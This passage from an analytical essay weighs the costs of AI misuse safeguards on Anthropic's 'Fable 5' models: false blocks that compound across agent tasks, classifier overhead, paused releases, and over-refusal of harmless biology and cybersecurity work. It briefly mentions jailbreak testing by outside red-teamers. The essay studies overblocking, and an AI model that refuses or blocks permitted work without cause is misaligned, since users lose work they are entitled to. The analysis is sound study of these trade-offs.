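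A classifier that blocks few calls can still disrupt a much larger share of an agent's tasks. Suppose an agent calls a model 200 times per task, and a classifier wrongly blocks 0.05 percent of calls at random. About 9.5 percent of tasks will then have at least one block. If one block ruins the whole task, users lose 9.5 percent of the agent's work, 190 times the block rate. This is close to a worst case, because real false alarms cluster in a few tasks and many agents can continue with a weaker model. But on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task where the safeguards intervened.

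Safeguards can also come with conditions that some customers can't accept. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on models of that class for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. A company that can't let a supplier store its data could not have used the model, even if no classifier would have flagged its requests. Anthropic later developed a system that lets such customers keep the data in their own cloud storage.

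Running and improving the classifiers takes resources too. The first system added an estimated 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model, more than twice the 10 percent that Leike thought might be prohibitive. The probe cascade adds only about 1 percent, but safeguards staffing has grown. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving people from other teams. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company has since moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. Many of them had been building models.

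The largest drawback that refusal rates don't measure may be delayed releases. In an essay on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". He said the pause had pushed back some launches, and he counted it among several "costly delays". He also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, for reasons of security and alignment rather than the classifiers.

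Published refusal rates leave out the pause, because a model that nobody can use receives no requests to refuse. Yet users could easily lose more from the pause than from refusals. Suppose the pause lasts ten weeks and the new model would have been 10 percent more useful than the current one. Users then lose the equivalent of one week's use. If all requests were equally valuable, a classifier that refused 0.05 percent of them would take 2,000 weeks, or about 38 years, to cause the same loss. Both the ten weeks and the 10 percent are invented, but if either were a third as large, the loss from the pause would still outweigh more than a decade of refusals.

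Someone who thinks safety is a small burden could reply that a delay of this kind happens once, while refusals continue for as long as people use the model. Developers also get faster with practice. Leike wrote that aligning GPT-3 took OpenAI about nine months, but that the company could later align a model in three because it reused data and code.

But Leike also warned that the same methods would eventually stop working on more capable models and developers would need new ones. Something similar seems to have happened with classifiers. A narrow system was good enough for Sonnet 4.5 but not for Fable 5, and by November Anthropic's classifiers weren't good enough for its newest models. If each generation needs better classifiers than the last, the delay will recur.

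The main weakness of the argument from low refusal rates is that it counts only the classifiers, which were one part of what was needed to make the models in the published studies safe. The evidence still supports the narrower conclusion that developers have made it much harder for novices to get weapons help from a chatbot, with very little loss to the average user.

### Whether Fable 5 shows the opposite

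One could draw the opposite conclusion from Fable 5, that safety makes a model much less useful when the danger is serious. When Anthropic needed strong protection on a very capable model, it blocked nearly all of biology, interrupted ordinary programming and annoyed many of its customers.

This argument and the one it opposes both depend on the assumption that safety requires the settings of a particular system. But those settings were deliberately cautious, and Anthropic said at launch that they were stricter than ideal.

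The blocking also fell quickly. Biology fallbacks dropped by about 85 percent within two months, and cybersecurity interventions on Claude Code dropped by about 60 percent in September, though Anthropic had raised their level in July. If a few weeks of work can remove most of the blocking, then most of it resulted from releasing early.

Low refusal rates show that safety has little downside only if the safeguards still block misuse. Anthropic published no jailbreak results with the August biology update. The evidence is better for cybersecurity, where Anthropic tested the new safeguards itself, commissioned two outside organizations to test them, and had the security company Gray Swan run automated attacks. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Less severe jailbreaks may still exist, and Anthropic doesn't compare how many attacks succeeded before and after the change.

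Blocking fell, but we don't know how much of the fall came without a loss of security. If the new biology classifier is as hard to fool as the old one, about 85 percent of the original fallbacks added no lasting protection. If it is easier to fool, some of the original blocking was needed for the earlier level of security, and Anthropic later decided to accept less security in order to block less.

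Even at launch, users probably lost little on average. If fallbacks affected 5 percent of sessions and each one reduced the session's value by a tenth, users lost 0.5 percent overall. Fable 5 is much better evidence of a large loss to one group, the professional biologists who can't get into a verification program. More accurate classifiers can't fully prevent that loss, because a weapons developer could send some of the biologists' requests word for word.

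### Compared with what?

People who disagree about how much users lose because of Fable 5's safeguards may be comparing the guarded model with different alternatives: the same model without safeguards, a rival's model, or no release at all.

Suppose an unguarded Fable 5 is worth 100 to a user, the older Opus 4.8 is worth 90 and the best rival is worth 95. The guarded Fable 5 falls back to Opus 4.8 in 5 percent of an average user's sessions and in all of a biologist's sessions. All the numbers are invented except the 5 percent, which is Anthropic's upper limit at launch.

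| | Average user | Biologist |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the guarded Fable 5 | 99.5 | 90 |
| Compared with the same model unguarded | −0.5 | −10 |
| Compared with the rival | +4.5 | −5 |
| Compared with no release | +9.5 | 0 |

The average user loses slightly or gains a lot, depending on the comparison, but the biologist never gains and would be better off using the rival.

Comparing a guarded model with the same model unguarded shows what the safeguards take away. Refusal rates concern this comparison, which also matches the usual definition of an alignment tax. By this measure, some safety work has a net benefit. Leike reports that people on average preferred the answers of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. A misuse classifier, by contrast, can only block a harmless user's answers or replace them with another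 model's, so adding one will almost always make the model less useful for harmless work.

Classifiers can, however, make a release possible. Axios points out that Anthropic released a public version of a model of this class less than three months after saying that no existing safeguards were sufficient for one. Until then, only a small group of organizations had access. Anthropic also says it can offer Fable 5.2 to all users because its safeguards guard against misuse. The classifiers gave most people a better model than they would have had without a release.

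This comparison is easy to abuse, because the developer decides what would have happened without the safeguards. A company could defend any amount of overblocking by saying that it would otherwise have released nothing. Anthropic's use of this argument is fairly believable, since it had already held back one model of this class in April and paused further releases in November. But the benefit is temporary. Anthropic estimates that waiting for better biology safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. After that period, the fair comparison is with a Fable 5 that had narrower safeguards from the start.

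A comparison with rivals matters most to customers choosing a provider. In June, Anthropic's users had little to gain, on average, from switching. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 with fallbacks came first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Opus 4.8 came second, four points behind, so users whose requests fell back to it still got an answer from the second-ranked model.

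An overall ranking doesn't help users when the fallback model also refuses their request. In the diagnostic test from the last section, two Chinese models answered a scientist's question that Opus 5.5 had refused, so they were clearly better for that scientist despite ranking lower overall.

### Whether users left because of blocks

If blocks were a serious problem for users, some of them should have left. Users did complain. Fortune (2026) reported at Fable 5's launch that some had already criticized Anthropic's safety filters for blocking harmless requests, and Anthropic later said that Fable 5.1 addressed customer feedback about safeguards, price and data retention. But Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how many people stopped using Claude, or used it less, because of blocks.

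Image generators provide the closest thing to an example. Leike notes that OpenAI launched DALL·E 2 with more conservative safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had, and that these safeguards made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. The two competitors became more widely used, but Leike warns that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in several other ways.

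Anthropic's finances don't settle the question either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the company's filing for its stock market listing, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that Anthropic's huge growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. The stricter cybersecurity classifier launched in July, at the start of that quarter, so blocks might have contributed. But Anthropic also loosened its biology safeguards in August and its cybersecurity safeguards in September, and growth can slow for many reasons unrelated to classifiers. Mowshowitz thinks growth probably picked up again in the fourth quarter.

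Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent after Amodei's announcement in November. Investors apparently didn't expect the delay to do much damage, though they may have been reacting to something else in the announcement. They also aren't the people whose requests the classifiers block.

Amodei's statements support both sides. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's aim as showing that a company can "build carefully and succeed commercially". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. A company can give up a lot for safety and still grow very fast, so Anthropic's success doesn't show that safety cost it little.

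A developer could measure the effect of blocks on its users fairly easily. Harmless requests that score just above a classifier's threshold differ very little from those just below it, but the system blocks only the ones above. If blocked users came back less often over the following month than users whose requests narrowly passed, the block was probably the reason. Making the same comparison separately for refusals and fallbacks would show how much of the harm a fallback avoids. No developer appears to have published such a comparison.
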